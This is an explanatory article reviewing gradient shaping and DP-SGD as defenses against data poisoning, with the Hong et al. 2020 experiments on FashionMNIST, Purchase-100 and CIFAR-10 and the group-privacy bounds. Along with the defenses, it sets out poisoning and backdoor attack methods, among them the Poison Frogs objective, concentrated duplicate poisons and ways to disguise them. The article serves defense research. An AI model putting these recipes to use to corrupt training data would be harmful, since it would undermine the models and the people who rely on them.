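# Gradient shaping and DP-SGD as defenses against data poisoning

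## What is gradient shaping, and how does DP-SGD carry it out?

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Gradient shaping defends against this by keeping the update from any one example from being much larger than the others or pointing in a very different direction, without first identifying which examples are poisoned. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) proposed the idea and tested it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which a team mostly at Google had published in 2016 to stop models from exposing private information in their training data.

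### How one example moves a model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model's answer on a given example is. The gradient of that loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way. At each step $t$ the training program draws a small random batch $B$ of examples, averages their gradients and updates the parameters:

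$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; x_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. Each term in the sum is a per-example gradient, which has a direction and a length (the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Averaging does not limit the influence of a long gradient, so an example whose gradient is fifty times as long as the others' counts fifty times as much in that step.

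Hong and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the model and the training method but cannot change either. The attacker can only add poison to the data, either before training starts or when the owner later retrains the model on fresh data. The poison therefore affects the model only through this sum.

### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls "availability poisoning", lowers the model's accuracy across all kinds of input. The simplest version changes labels, for example by marking pictures of coats as dresses, and may need to alter a large share of the training data to do much damage. In an early case, attackers fed a spam filter "spam" filled with words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to reject ordinary mail.

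A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen test examples but otherwise leaves it working normally, so a routine accuracy check doesn't reveal the attack. A backdoor attack trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. The first backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch as the trigger to some of the training images and changed those images' labels.

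Any of these attacks can also be clean-label, meaning that the altered examples keep labels that look correct to a human. Clean-label attacks are harder to spot, and NIST considers them the more realistic threat when someone other than the attacker labels the data. For example, anyone can submit malware samples, which antivirus software then labels.

### Why not find the poison and throw it out?

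Most defenses before 2020 tried to find and remove poisoned training examples. Outlier removal, also called data sanitization, deletes examples that stand out. One such method, RONI, drops an example if adding it makes the model less accurate. This works against some indiscriminate attacks but fails against targeted poison, which need not reduce overall accuracy. An extended version, tRONI, checks for misclassified targets instead, but the defender has to know beforehand which targets the attacker has chosen.

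Hong and colleagues objected more generally that sanitization methods judge how strange an example is by its nearest neighbours, its training loss or its position in a compressed representation of the data, all of which depend on the particular dataset or model. Such measures give little basis for detecting poison that looks just like clean data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), also describes attacks that fool anomaly detectors by placing the poisoned inputs close to one another, so that none looks isolated. Five years later, NIST still found that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

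Hong and colleagues acknowledge that successful outlier removal would satisfy the requirements of gradient shaping, since a deleted poison contributes no gradient. But a poison that a filter misses enters training at full strength, whereas a limit on every example would still apply to it. Hong and colleagues also list as an advantage that their approach needs little computation. This is too favorable, since computing a separate gradient for every example is the slowest part of DP-SGD, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training.

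### From features to gradients

The case for gradient shaping starts from two mechanisms by which, according to Hong and colleagues, poison affects a model. In feature collision, the poison contradicts the clean data. For example, a picture of a coat labelled "dress" pushes the model to unlearn the features it uses to recognise coats. Indiscriminate attacks rely on collisions in features that matter for most test examples. In feature insertion, the model learns something new from the poison, such as an association between a white square and the label "coat". Clean examples have no white square, so the model still classifies them correctly. Hong and colleagues hold that targeted attacks use both mechanisms, with the collisions limited to features that matter for a few targets.

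The term "feature collision" can be confusing because it has another, more common meaning in the literature. Goldblum and colleagues use it for a family of clean-label targeted attacks in which the attacker alters an image so slightly that it still looks like its own class, but the network's internal representation of it moves close to that of the target. In this sense, the poison collides with the target rather than with what the network learns from clean data.

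The argument is that in either case the poison has to change the model in ways that clean data would not, so its gradients should be longer than clean ones and point in different directions. Hong and colleagues preferred to look at gradients during training rather than the finished model's loss, because a successful targeted attack can end at about as low a loss as training on clean data, differing only in the path training takes.

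### The FashionMNIST measurements

To check this, Hong and colleagues poisoned FashionMNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), they averaged the gradients of the poisoned and clean examples separately, then compared the two averages by magnitude ratio and cosine similarity. The magnitude ratio is the length of the average poison gradient divided by the length of the average clean one. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

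For feature collision, they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". A blending ratio α set how much of the coat showed through. They added 100 such images to 10,800 clean ones, half dresses and half coats, and trained a simple linear model from scratch for 40 epochs. Then they retrained a small neural network that had already learned all ten classes for 20 epochs, with the same 100 poisons in the data.

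Poison gradients had larger norms than clean ones in both settings. The gap was wider on retraining because the network already fitted the clean data, so the clean gradients had shrunk. The cosine similarity between poison and clean gradients was negative in both settings, so the poison gradients partly opposed the clean ones. As α rose, the pattern became more consistent, and on retraining the similarity moved towards −1.

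For feature insertion, they pasted a white square into the top-left corner of randomly chosen images, labelled these "coat", and added them to the full training set at a rate of 1%. The squares ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14, on images 28 pixels wide. Early in retraining, the poison and clean gradients differed markedly in length, much as before. The difference then faded, and by the end both the ratio and the cosine similarity were close to zero. Taken at face value, a ratio near zero means that the poison gradients had become *shorter* than the clean ones. A cosine similarity near zero means that the two no longer pointed in opposing directions, but had not become aligned either.

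Hong and colleagues interpret this as the network learning the new feature with little change to the old ones. Later work on backdoors supports this interpretation. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the loss under nine backdoor attacks and found that it always fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. In six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs, so those examples then produced only small gradients.

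So poison gradients are larger than clean ones, but for inserted features only briefly. A limit on gradient length has to take effect in the first epochs, before the model has learned the trigger.

Hong and colleagues' claim that the gradient differences grow as the poison gets stronger has held up less well. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defenses, confirmed that poisoned examples have significantly larger gradients, but found that more poison and stronger triggers went with *smaller* poison gradients. This is likely because, as just explained, the model learns a trigger sooner when it is more plentiful and obvious. The claim fits the blended coats and dresses better than it fits backdoors.

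The paper also contains a table that extends the finding to earlier attacks by inference. Hong and colleagues worked out which mechanism each attack uses and inferred from the FashionMNIST experiments what its gradients should look like, without measuring them attack by attack. Nine of the table's eleven rows have entries for gradient differences. Magnitude is always "High", and orientation is either "High" or "Unstable / High". The entries are blank in the other two rows, both for one early work by Barreno and colleagues. At that point, the direct evidence for a signature common to all poisoning came from one dataset and two hand-made kinds of poison. Hong and colleagues' later experiments added measurements for a few real attacks.

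From this analysis, they defined gradient shaping as a property of a defense. A defense has this property if it reduces the differences in magnitude and orientation between poison and clean gradients before the gradients are used to update the model's parameters. The definition does not specify how the defense should do this.

### DP-SGD step by step

For a method they turned to privacy research, where the problem looks much the same. A model that leans heavily on one person's record may reveal it, so private training has to limit what any single record can do. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the version of DP-SGD that became standard. It changes ordinary training in two places. After computing the gradient $g_i$ of each example in the batch, the algorithm clips it to a maximum length $C$, the clipping norm:

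$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2}\right)$$

A gradient shorter than $C$ passes through untouched; a longer one shrinks to length $C$. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, divides by the batch size and takes the step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\Bigl(\sigma C z + \sum_{i \in B} \bar{g}_i\Bigr)$$

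Here $z$ is a list of independent random draws, one for each parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scales with $\sigma C$, so the noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets its size relative to the largest contribution one example can make. When $\sigma = 1$, the noise's standard deviation in any direction equals the length of that largest contribution. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on proving to outsiders that a training run was private, uses the same update.

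The pseudocode in the appendix of Hong and colleagues is looser than the standard form. It computes one gradient for the whole mini-batch, with no index for single examples and no sum or average, and it adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2 C^2$. The missing index matters most, because someone who followed the pseudocode exactly would clip the batch gradient as a whole, which shortens the step without changing the poison's share of it. Clipping limits the influence of single examples only if it comes before the averaging. The slip seems confined to the write-up, since the paper's text describes clipping individual gradients and the experiments used TensorFlow Privacy, a software library that handles examples one at a time.

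What clipping and noise buy together is a guarantee called differential privacy. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ by the presence of one example, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one example can make any outcome of training at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as before, plus a small probability $\delta$. That factor is about 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 10$, which is almost no guarantee. Abadi and colleagues calculated that 10,000 steps with noise level $\sigma = 4$, each on 1% of the data, give $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$ for $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

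If the one extra example is a poison and $S$ is the set of models the attacker wants, the formula limits the attack, but this limit weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows. Hong and colleagues did not rely on this limit. They left out the part of the algorithm that tracks $\varepsilon$ and chose $C$ and $\sigma$ only for their effect on poisoning and accuracy.

### One batch, worked through

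Suppose a batch holds 99 clean examples whose gradients all have length 1 and point the same way, and one poison whose gradient has length 7.5 and points the opposite way. (Hong and colleagues measured a similar average ratio, 7.46, in one targeted attack.) The lengths add up to 106.5, and the poison contributes about 7% of that. Clipping at $C = 1$ leaves the clean gradients unchanged and shortens the poison's gradient to length 1, so its share drops to 1%, the same as each clean example's.

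At $C = 4$ the poison would keep a share of about 4%, and at $C = 8$ clipping would have no effect. Lowering $C$ below 1 would leave the poison's share at 1% in this batch, because every gradient would then shrink alike.

If ten of the hundred examples are poison, then without clipping they supply 75 of a total length of 165, about 45%, and the net push in the clean direction falls to 90 − 75 = 15. Clipping at 1 reduces the poison's share to 10% and raises the net push to 80. Ten poisons still have ten times the pull of one, because clipping limits the pull of each poison but not their total. An attacker who can plant more examples can therefore regain some of the lost influence.

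Noise alone does not close this gap. With $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$, the noise along the poison's direction has a standard deviation of 1, which is enough to mask one poisoned example's clipped gradient in a single step. But ten poisoned examples with gradients that point the same way can have a combined effect well above the noise. Repetition also helps the attacker, because over 100 steps a constant push adds up to 100 times its size, while independent noise grows only about tenfold.

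### Does it align the directions?

Gradient shaping's second requirement is that poison and clean gradients differ less in direction. Hong and colleagues argue that the noise DP-SGD adds achieves this by making the gradients hard to tell apart, and that it also stops the gradients of several poisons from lining up with one another. Goldblum and colleagues also write in their survey that this noise reduces the difference in direction.

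The update rule gives reason to doubt that DP-SGD changes the angles between individual examples' gradients, though this is an inference from the algorithm that Hong and colleagues did not test separately. Clipping multiplies a gradient by a positive number, which changes its length but not its direction. Two gradients with a cosine similarity of −0.8 before clipping still have a cosine similarity of −0.8 afterward. The standard algorithm adds noise once per step, to the sum of the gradients, so the noise doesn't change the angles between them either.

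If DP-SGD added separate noise to every gradient, as the paper's wording suggests, the cosine similarity between any two gradients, clean or poison, would tend to move towards zero. Opposed gradients would look less opposed, but similar gradients would also look less similar, so the noise would not align them. The noise also averages to zero, so it favours no direction over a long run, as Hong and colleagues concede when they discuss attacks with many poisons.

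Their own measurement does not show alignment either. In the targeted attack mentioned above, DP-SGD cut the average magnitude ratio from 7.46 to 1.14, close to parity. For direction, they report only that the standard deviation of cosine similarity fell from 0.073 to 0.01, which means the angle varied less, not that it was small.

Clipping changes the direction of the *batch* gradient because it shortens some per-example gradients more than others. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) found that the clipped gradient stays aligned with the true one when the per-example gradients are distributed nearly symmetrically. A few large gradients pointing the same way break that symmetry, and clipping then turns the sum away from them. If they come from poisoned examples, this is the change the defender wants, and it is probably the only way DP-SGD corrects the gradient's direction.

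Rare but honest examples can also have long gradients, and clipping shortens these just as it shortens those of poisons. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) trained models on handwritten digits with few examples of the digit 8, and separated the two errors that clipping introduces. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5% when only the length of the batch gradient was wrong, and 84.1% when only its direction was wrong. Noise added no such bias, and its errors tended to cancel out over training.

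## How well did DP-SGD work in the 2020 experiments?

DP-SGD did best against the smallest attacks. In Hong and colleagues' tests, it stopped most targeted attacks that used a single poisoned example, and it more than halved the modest damage from random label flipping. It failed against an optimized indiscriminate attack. Against targeted attacks with several poisoned examples, it brought the success rate close to zero only at noise levels that ruined the model's accuracy.

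### Data, models and measures

The tests used three datasets: Purchase-100, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Purchase-100 contains shoppers' records, each covering 100 frequently bought products, and the task is to sort the shoppers into 100 shopping styles. Hong and colleagues trained on 10,000 of these records. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The models were small even for 2020: logistic regression (a linear classifier), a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and a convolutional network (the usual design for images) with two convolutional layers.

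Hong and colleagues measured the effect of indiscriminate attacks by the relative accuracy drop (RAD), which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy of the clean model. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, its RAD is 0.1. They also used RAD to measure the accuracy lost because of the defense itself.

The success rate of targeted attacks was the share of targets that the model misclassified. An attack counted as a success if the model misclassified its target after any epoch of retraining and overall accuracy hardly fell.

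The 2020 experiments used clipping norms $C$ from 0.1 to 8, first without noise, and then added noise at a fixed $C$. In the indiscriminate tests, the noise multiplier $\sigma$ never exceeded 0.1, because the experiments excluded noise that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. In the targeted tests, $\sigma$ went up to 4.

The attacks came from earlier work, and the simplest is random label flipping. The stronger indiscriminate attack comes from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), and the targeted one from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018). The table gives the main results, where "Cost" is the RAD caused by the defense.

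| Attack | Data and model | No defense | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 40% poison | FashionMNIST (2 classes), linear | RAD 0.028 | RAD 0.011 (C = 4) | Worse than clipping alone |
| Steinhardt and colleagues, 40% poison | FashionMNIST (2 classes), linear | RAD 0.178 | RAD 0.217 (C = 2); no gain at C = 4 to 8 | No gain |
| Poison Frogs, one poison | Purchase-100, linear | 46.58% success | 9.33% (C = 0.1; cost below 0.1) | 8.97% (C = 4, σ = 0.01; cost below 0.1) |
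| Poison Frogs, one poison | FashionMNIST, one hidden layer | – | 1.33% (C = 1; cost 0.04) | 0% (C = 2, σ = 0.8; cost below 0.1) |
| Poison Frogs, one poison | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 50% success | 21% (C = 0.1; cost 0.48) | 21.21% (C = 0.1, σ = 0.4; cost 0.15) |
| Poison Frogs, many poisons | Purchase-100, linear | 100% success | At least 94.67% (cost 0.011 at C = 0.1) | 7.14% (C = 4, σ = 0.4; cost 0.748) |
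| Poison Frogs, many poisons | Purchase-100, one hidden layer | – | – | 0% (σ = 1; cost 0.612) |

### Label flipping

Both indiscriminate attacks targeted a linear classifier that separates coats from dresses in FashionMNIST. "40% poison" means 40 poisons for every 100 clean examples, so the training data contained 10,800 clean images and 4,320 poisons, or about 29% poison. Hong and colleagues trained with DP-Adam, which applies DP-SGD's clipping and noise to Adam, a common variant of SGD.

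Clipping norms between 2 and 8 roughly halved the damage from label flipping, and $C = 4$ did best. Tighter clipping brought no further gain, and adding noise made things worse. But even the undefended model lost less than 3% of its accuracy when more than a quarter of its training data was mislabelled. The flipped images looked like ordinary ones, so the more numerous clean images had more influence on what the model learned. During training, the model's predictions matched the labels of over 80% of the clean images but under 30% of the poisons.

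The effect on the gradients was also slight. The magnitude ratio fell from 2.527 to 2.221, so the average poison gradient was still more than twice as long as the average clean one.

### An attack that clipping made worse

Steinhardt and colleagues designed their attack for a defender who first deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. Let $F$ be the set of points that the outlier filter lets through, $n$ the number of clean examples $D_c$, and $p$ the number of poisons divided by $n$. The attack comes out of solving

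$$\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y) + p \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \right]$$

In each round, the attacker finds the permitted point on which the current model has the highest loss $\ell$, adds it to the poison, and updates the model on the clean data and that point. For any model, a single point has the highest loss, so the poison tends to concentrate at a few points. On a set of film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true center of each class.

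DP training gave no protection here. Clipping norms of 4 to 8 didn't reduce the RAD at any poison level, and at $C = 2$ the RAD rose from 0.178 to 0.217. Hong and colleagues looked at the poison to find out why. Of the 4,320 images, 3,970 were copies of one coat, and the other 350 were copies of two dresses. The linear model fitted these three images first, which set its decision boundary, and the clean data then barely moved it. Throughout training, the model's accuracy was above 90% on the poison and below 80% on the clean images, the reverse of what happened with label flipping.

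This explanation fits how clipping works, since clipping limits each copy's gradient but not their sum. With $C = 4$, the magnitude ratio for this attack rose from 2.497 to 3.645, and accuracy did not recover. Directly after giving the ratios, Hong and colleagues conclude that poison gradients are smaller under DP training and that the poison therefore has less influence. That may be true of label flipping, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for this attack.

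The ratio may be high partly because it compares averaged gradients. Identical images have identical gradients, so their average is as long as each one, whereas the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel. Clipping every example's gradient to the same length would not remove this difference.

Hong and colleagues call the attack "unrealistic" because it repeats odd images many times. A person looking through the data, or a program that deletes duplicates, would probably catch them. But the repetition is easy to disguise. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that an attacker can add a little random noise to each copy and still keep the poison concentrated. They also proved that, in a common setting, concentrating the poison doesn't weaken the attack. If the defender trains logistic regression or a similar two-class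 linear model, and the filter's permitted region for each class is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points), copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could.

Koh and colleagues also found a result that resembles the bad one at $C = 2$, but with regularization, a penalty on large parameters. On a spam dataset, with a filter that removed points far from their class center, the poisoned model's test error generally rose as they strengthened the penalty, even though the penalty limits how far any one example can move a model. Their explanation is that a more constrained model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data well. Clipping is a different kind of limit, so the parallel is loose, but both methods reduce the influence of clean examples along with that of the poisons.

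### One poison

Poison Frogs is a clean-label attack. The attacker picks a target $t$, say a photograph of a fish that the model should mistake for a dog, and a base image $b$ that really shows a dog. The poison is the image $x$ that minimizes

$$\lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal representation just before its final layer. The second term keeps the poison looking like the dog, so a human labels it "dog". The first makes the network represent it like the fish. When the model learns to call the poison a dog, the target next to it tends to change class as well.

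A single poison can be enough if only the final layer is retrained. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded this way on all 1,099 targets in a task of telling dogs from fish. When every layer could change, the network learned to separate the poison from the target again, and they needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target, to succeed about 60% of the time.

Hong and colleagues trained each model for 100 epochs on clean data, then retrained it for 50 epochs with the poison included. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and 100 candidate base images for each target, and counted the attack as successful if any of the resulting poisons worked. This favors the attacker, who in reality could not try 100 poisons separately and then choose one that worked. The drop in attack success from 46.58% to 9.33% on Purchase-100 is therefore a strong result for such a simple defense.

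The percentages are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The attack began with 100 targets, but the counts given for Purchase-100 cover only 73 to 78 of them, and 46.58% is 34 out of 73. With about 75 targets, a single target changes the result by 1.3 percentage points. The FashionMNIST result of 1.33% with clipping matches one success in 75, so it may differ from the 0% result with noise by only one image.

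On CIFAR-10 the defense was much weaker. With clipping at 0.1, about a fifth of the attacks still succeeded, and the RAD was 0.48, which would take a model from 70% accuracy to about 36%. Adding noise at $\sigma = 0.4$ left the success rate unchanged but lowered the RAD to 0.15, or about 60% accuracy in the same example. This is strange because noise normally lowers accuracy. Hong and colleagues do not explain the result, but variation between training runs is one possible explanation.

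The fall in the magnitude ratio from 7.46 to 1.14, mentioned earlier, comes from a single Purchase-100 target. The attack on this target succeeded under ordinary training and failed under DP-SGD with $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.1$.

### Many poisons

With batches of 100, one poison among 10,000 Purchase-100 records enters only one training step per epoch. An attacker with several poisons can influence more steps, or get several poisons into the same step. Hong and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on Purchase-100 and let the attacker add poisons until the target changed class.

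Clipping alone hardly lowered the attack's success rate, which stayed at or above 94.67% for the linear model, but it did raise the number of poisons needed. As $C$ fell from 8 to 0.1, the average rose from 1.08 to 5.43, and it levelled off at smaller norms. This fivefold increase probably overstates the benefit, because in another test on the same data a model with no defense took 1.79 poisons on average, and relative to that figure the increase is about threefold. The increase makes little difference to an attacker who can upload five records as easily as one.

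Adding noise stopped most or all of these attacks, depending on the model. With $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, the success rate against the linear model fell to 7.14%, and the attacks that still worked needed 27.5 poisons on average. For the network with a hidden layer, the rate fell to zero at $\sigma = 1$. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced a later poisoning attack, cites Hong and colleagues for the view that noise is the key to the defense.

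A RAD of 0.748 means that the model lost three-quarters of its accuracy. Even a perfect classifier would be right only 25% of the time after such a loss, and 39% of the time after the larger model's loss of 0.612. Suppose a clean model classifies 6,000 of 10,000 test records correctly. With a RAD of 0.748, protecting one record from the attacker would make the model wrong on about 4,500 more. These figures also don't show that noise acts on poison in particular, because a model that can barely learn from its clean data will not learn much from the poison either.

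Hong and colleagues blame the fixed size of the noise. Gradients shrink as a model learns, but DP-SGD keeps adding the same amount of noise, so late in training the noise outweighs what the model could still learn from the clean data. They propose measuring the average length of the per-example gradients in one epoch and setting the next epoch's noise in proportion. An attacker would have to control a large part of the data to manipulate that average. The change would require extra computation and void the privacy guarantee, and they left it for future work.

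The proposal has a likely weakness in the setting that prompted it. When an attacker poisons the retraining of a model that already fits its clean data, the average gradient is small from the start. Noise scaled to that average would also be small, even though the poisoned examples have much larger gradients. Clipping would still shrink those gradients, but the noise would hide less of what remained.

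### Protecting only one stage of training

DP-SGD is slow, and many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. Hong and colleagues therefore tested using DP-SGD in just one training stage at a time. On the linear Purchase-100 model, they used DP-Adam ($C = 4$, $\sigma = 0.01$) either for the original training on clean data or for the retraining on poisoned data.

Using DP-SGD in only one stage of training gave most of the benefit against a single poison. The attack's success rate fell from 46.58% to 17.81% when only the retraining used DP-SGD, and to 16.67% when only the original training did. With the same settings, the rate was 8.97% in the main experiment, which used DP-SGD in both stages.

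The 16.67% is surprising because nothing in that test limited the poison's gradient when it entered training. Hong and colleagues looked for an explanation in a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, where the DP-trained network learned a more complicated boundary and was more confident about points close to it. If the same holds for real data, a poison has to move the model further before the target changes class. They describe the toy network's behavior as overfitting, which is odd for a method that limits what a model can learn from any one example. A single two-dimensional example is also weak evidence for the explanation. Still, they recommend DP training to anyone who publishes a model for others to retrain.

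The two options differed more against many poisons. With a protected base model and ordinary retraining, every attack still succeeded, but attacks needed 3.47 poisons on average instead of 1.79. With an ordinary base model and protected retraining, the attack success rate fell to 61.64%, and successful attacks needed an average of 2.47 poisons. In the main many-poison test, clipping never reduced the success rate below 94%. Hong and colleagues note the lower success rate with protected retraining but do not explain it.

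### Limits of the design

All the results for indiscriminate attacks come from a linear model with two classes, and all the results for attacks with many poisons come from Purchase-100. The convolutional network, the tested model closest to a practical image classifier, was tested only against single poisons, and DP-SGD's result against them was weakest there. Scale matters because the loss of accuracy was already the main problem on CIFAR-10.

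The choice of $C$ also weakens the claim that the defense works without knowledge of the attack. Hong and colleagues picked the best values after seeing the attack results, which a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't do. These values ranged from 4 for label flipping to 0.1 for Poison Frogs on CIFAR-10. A value of 2 helped against label flipping but did harm against the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues.

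The success of the Poison Frogs attack depends on ordinary training choices. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the attack with 50 poisons in a setup close to the original, and it succeeded 92% of the time. When they trained with plain SGD and simple data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images), the rate fell to 51%. Simpler changes to training may therefore provide some of the protection that DP-SGD gave on images.

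Hong and colleagues did not include backdoors in their defense tests. They used white-square triggers to study gradients, but never trained a model with DP-SGD on triggered images to see whether the backdoor survived. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) nonetheless lists their paper among the first to consider DP-SGD as a defense against backdoors.

The 2020 experiments did not include an adaptive attack. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could add more poisons, but crafted each one without accounting for clipping or noise. This matters because many poisoning attacks do much worse under clipping until someone redesigns them for it, as *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports.

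Hong and colleagues concluded that no generic defense against poisoning yet existed, and that gradient shaping was a promising way to look for one but needed a better mechanism than DP-SGD.

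## Does the protection come from privacy, clipping or noise?

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, which together give differential privacy. Clipping, noise or the privacy guarantee could each protect against poisoning. When the noise is low enough to keep the model accurate, the protection most likely comes from clipping, although clipping doesn't always help. The privacy guarantee only limits attacks that use a few poisoned examples at most, but it can also be used to prove that such an attack would not change a particular prediction.

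### What privacy guarantees against several poisons

The definition of differential privacy covers a change of one example. To cover $k$ examples, change the dataset one example at a time and apply the definition at every step. If $\delta = 0$, each step multiplies a probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For two datasets $D$ and $\tilde{D}$ that differ in $k$ examples, and any set $S$ of models, this gives

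$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(\tilde{D}) \in S]$$

This extension is called group privacy. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses it to limit what a poisoning attack can achieve. The attacker knows the clean data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the random numbers drawn during training. The attacker may change, add or delete up to $k$ examples to lower some cost $C$ of the trained model, such as its squared distance from a model the attacker would prefer. Because training is random, the attacker tries to lower the expected cost, $J(\tilde{D})$, where $\tilde{D}$ is the poisoned dataset.

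Suppose the cost is never negative. Its expected value then equals the probability that it exceeds $a$, added up over all values of $a$ from zero upwards. For each $a$, the models with a cost above $a$ form a set, so group privacy applies:

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D)) > a]\,da \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon} \int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(\tilde{D})) > a]\,da = e^{k\varepsilon} J(\tilde{D})$$

It follows that $J(\tilde{D}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$, so no attack with $k$ poisons can push the expected cost below that fraction of its clean value. If the attacker wants to raise a loss instead, the same argument shows that the expected loss can grow by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

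How much protection this bound gives depends on $k\varepsilon$. With ten poisons, the floor is 37% of the clean cost at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but only about 0.005% at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is almost no protection. An attacker who wants to halve the cost needs at least seven poisons at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while at $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound doesn't rule out doing it with one.

DP-SGD gets a weaker version of this, because its guarantee has $\delta > 0$. Over $k$ examples, $\delta$ grows to

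$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

Abadi and colleagues calculated $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for one training run. With nine poisons, the $\delta$ term in that run's guarantee is 0.33. With ten it exceeds 1, which makes the guarantee empty because no probability can be greater than 1. Ma and colleagues also note that under pure $\varepsilon$-privacy, no finite number of poisons can reduce a positive expected cost to zero, but when $\delta$ is positive, the bound doesn't rule this out.

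The bound is almost irrelevant to the best results of Hong and colleagues. Their defense worked against label flipping, and against single poisons on Purchase-100, with either no noise or $\sigma = 0.01$. Without noise, $\varepsilon$ is infinite, and at $\sigma = 0.01$ the noise in one step is a hundredth of the largest contribution one example can make, so something other than the privacy guarantee must have protected those models.

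### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how well private learners resist poisoning in practice. They attacked two older methods of private training, objective perturbation and output perturbation, rather than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss function and minimizes the result. Output perturbation trains the model in the ordinary way and adds noise to the finished parameters. The attack picks $k$ training examples that seem likely to have the most influence, then adjusts their features (and, in regression, their labels) by gradient descent.

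On a toy problem with 317 points in the plane and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's objective (lower is better for the attacker) fell as the number of altered points, $k$, rose from 20 to 100. Altering ten points achieved little. When the attacker tried to pull the model towards chosen parameters, the objective was 3.43 with ten altered points and 1.20 when the attacker could alter every point.

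The attacks also worked on real data. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they pushed the learner towards classifying a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. On data for 1,598 red wines, with $\varepsilon = 1$, altering 100 wines markedly changed the predicted quality of one of the worst wines.

In all these tests the attacks stayed well short of what the bound allows. This is unsurprising at the upper end, where 100 poisons at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a floor of 0.005%. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may not be the best possible, or that the bound may be loose because it depends only on the privacy property and not on how the learner works. If a loose bound explains the gap, a private learner may resist poison for reasons that have little to do with privacy.

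### Private models that did worse

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argued that privacy itself is not a defense. They first objected that the bound above compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. But someone deciding whether to adopt private training needs to know how it compares with ordinary training.

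They proposed two measures for this. Vulnerability compares losses on the attacker's target:

$$V = \frac{L_{\text{defended, poisoned}} - L_{\text{ordinary, clean}}}{L_{\text{ordinary, poisoned}} - L_{\text{ordinary, clean}}}$$

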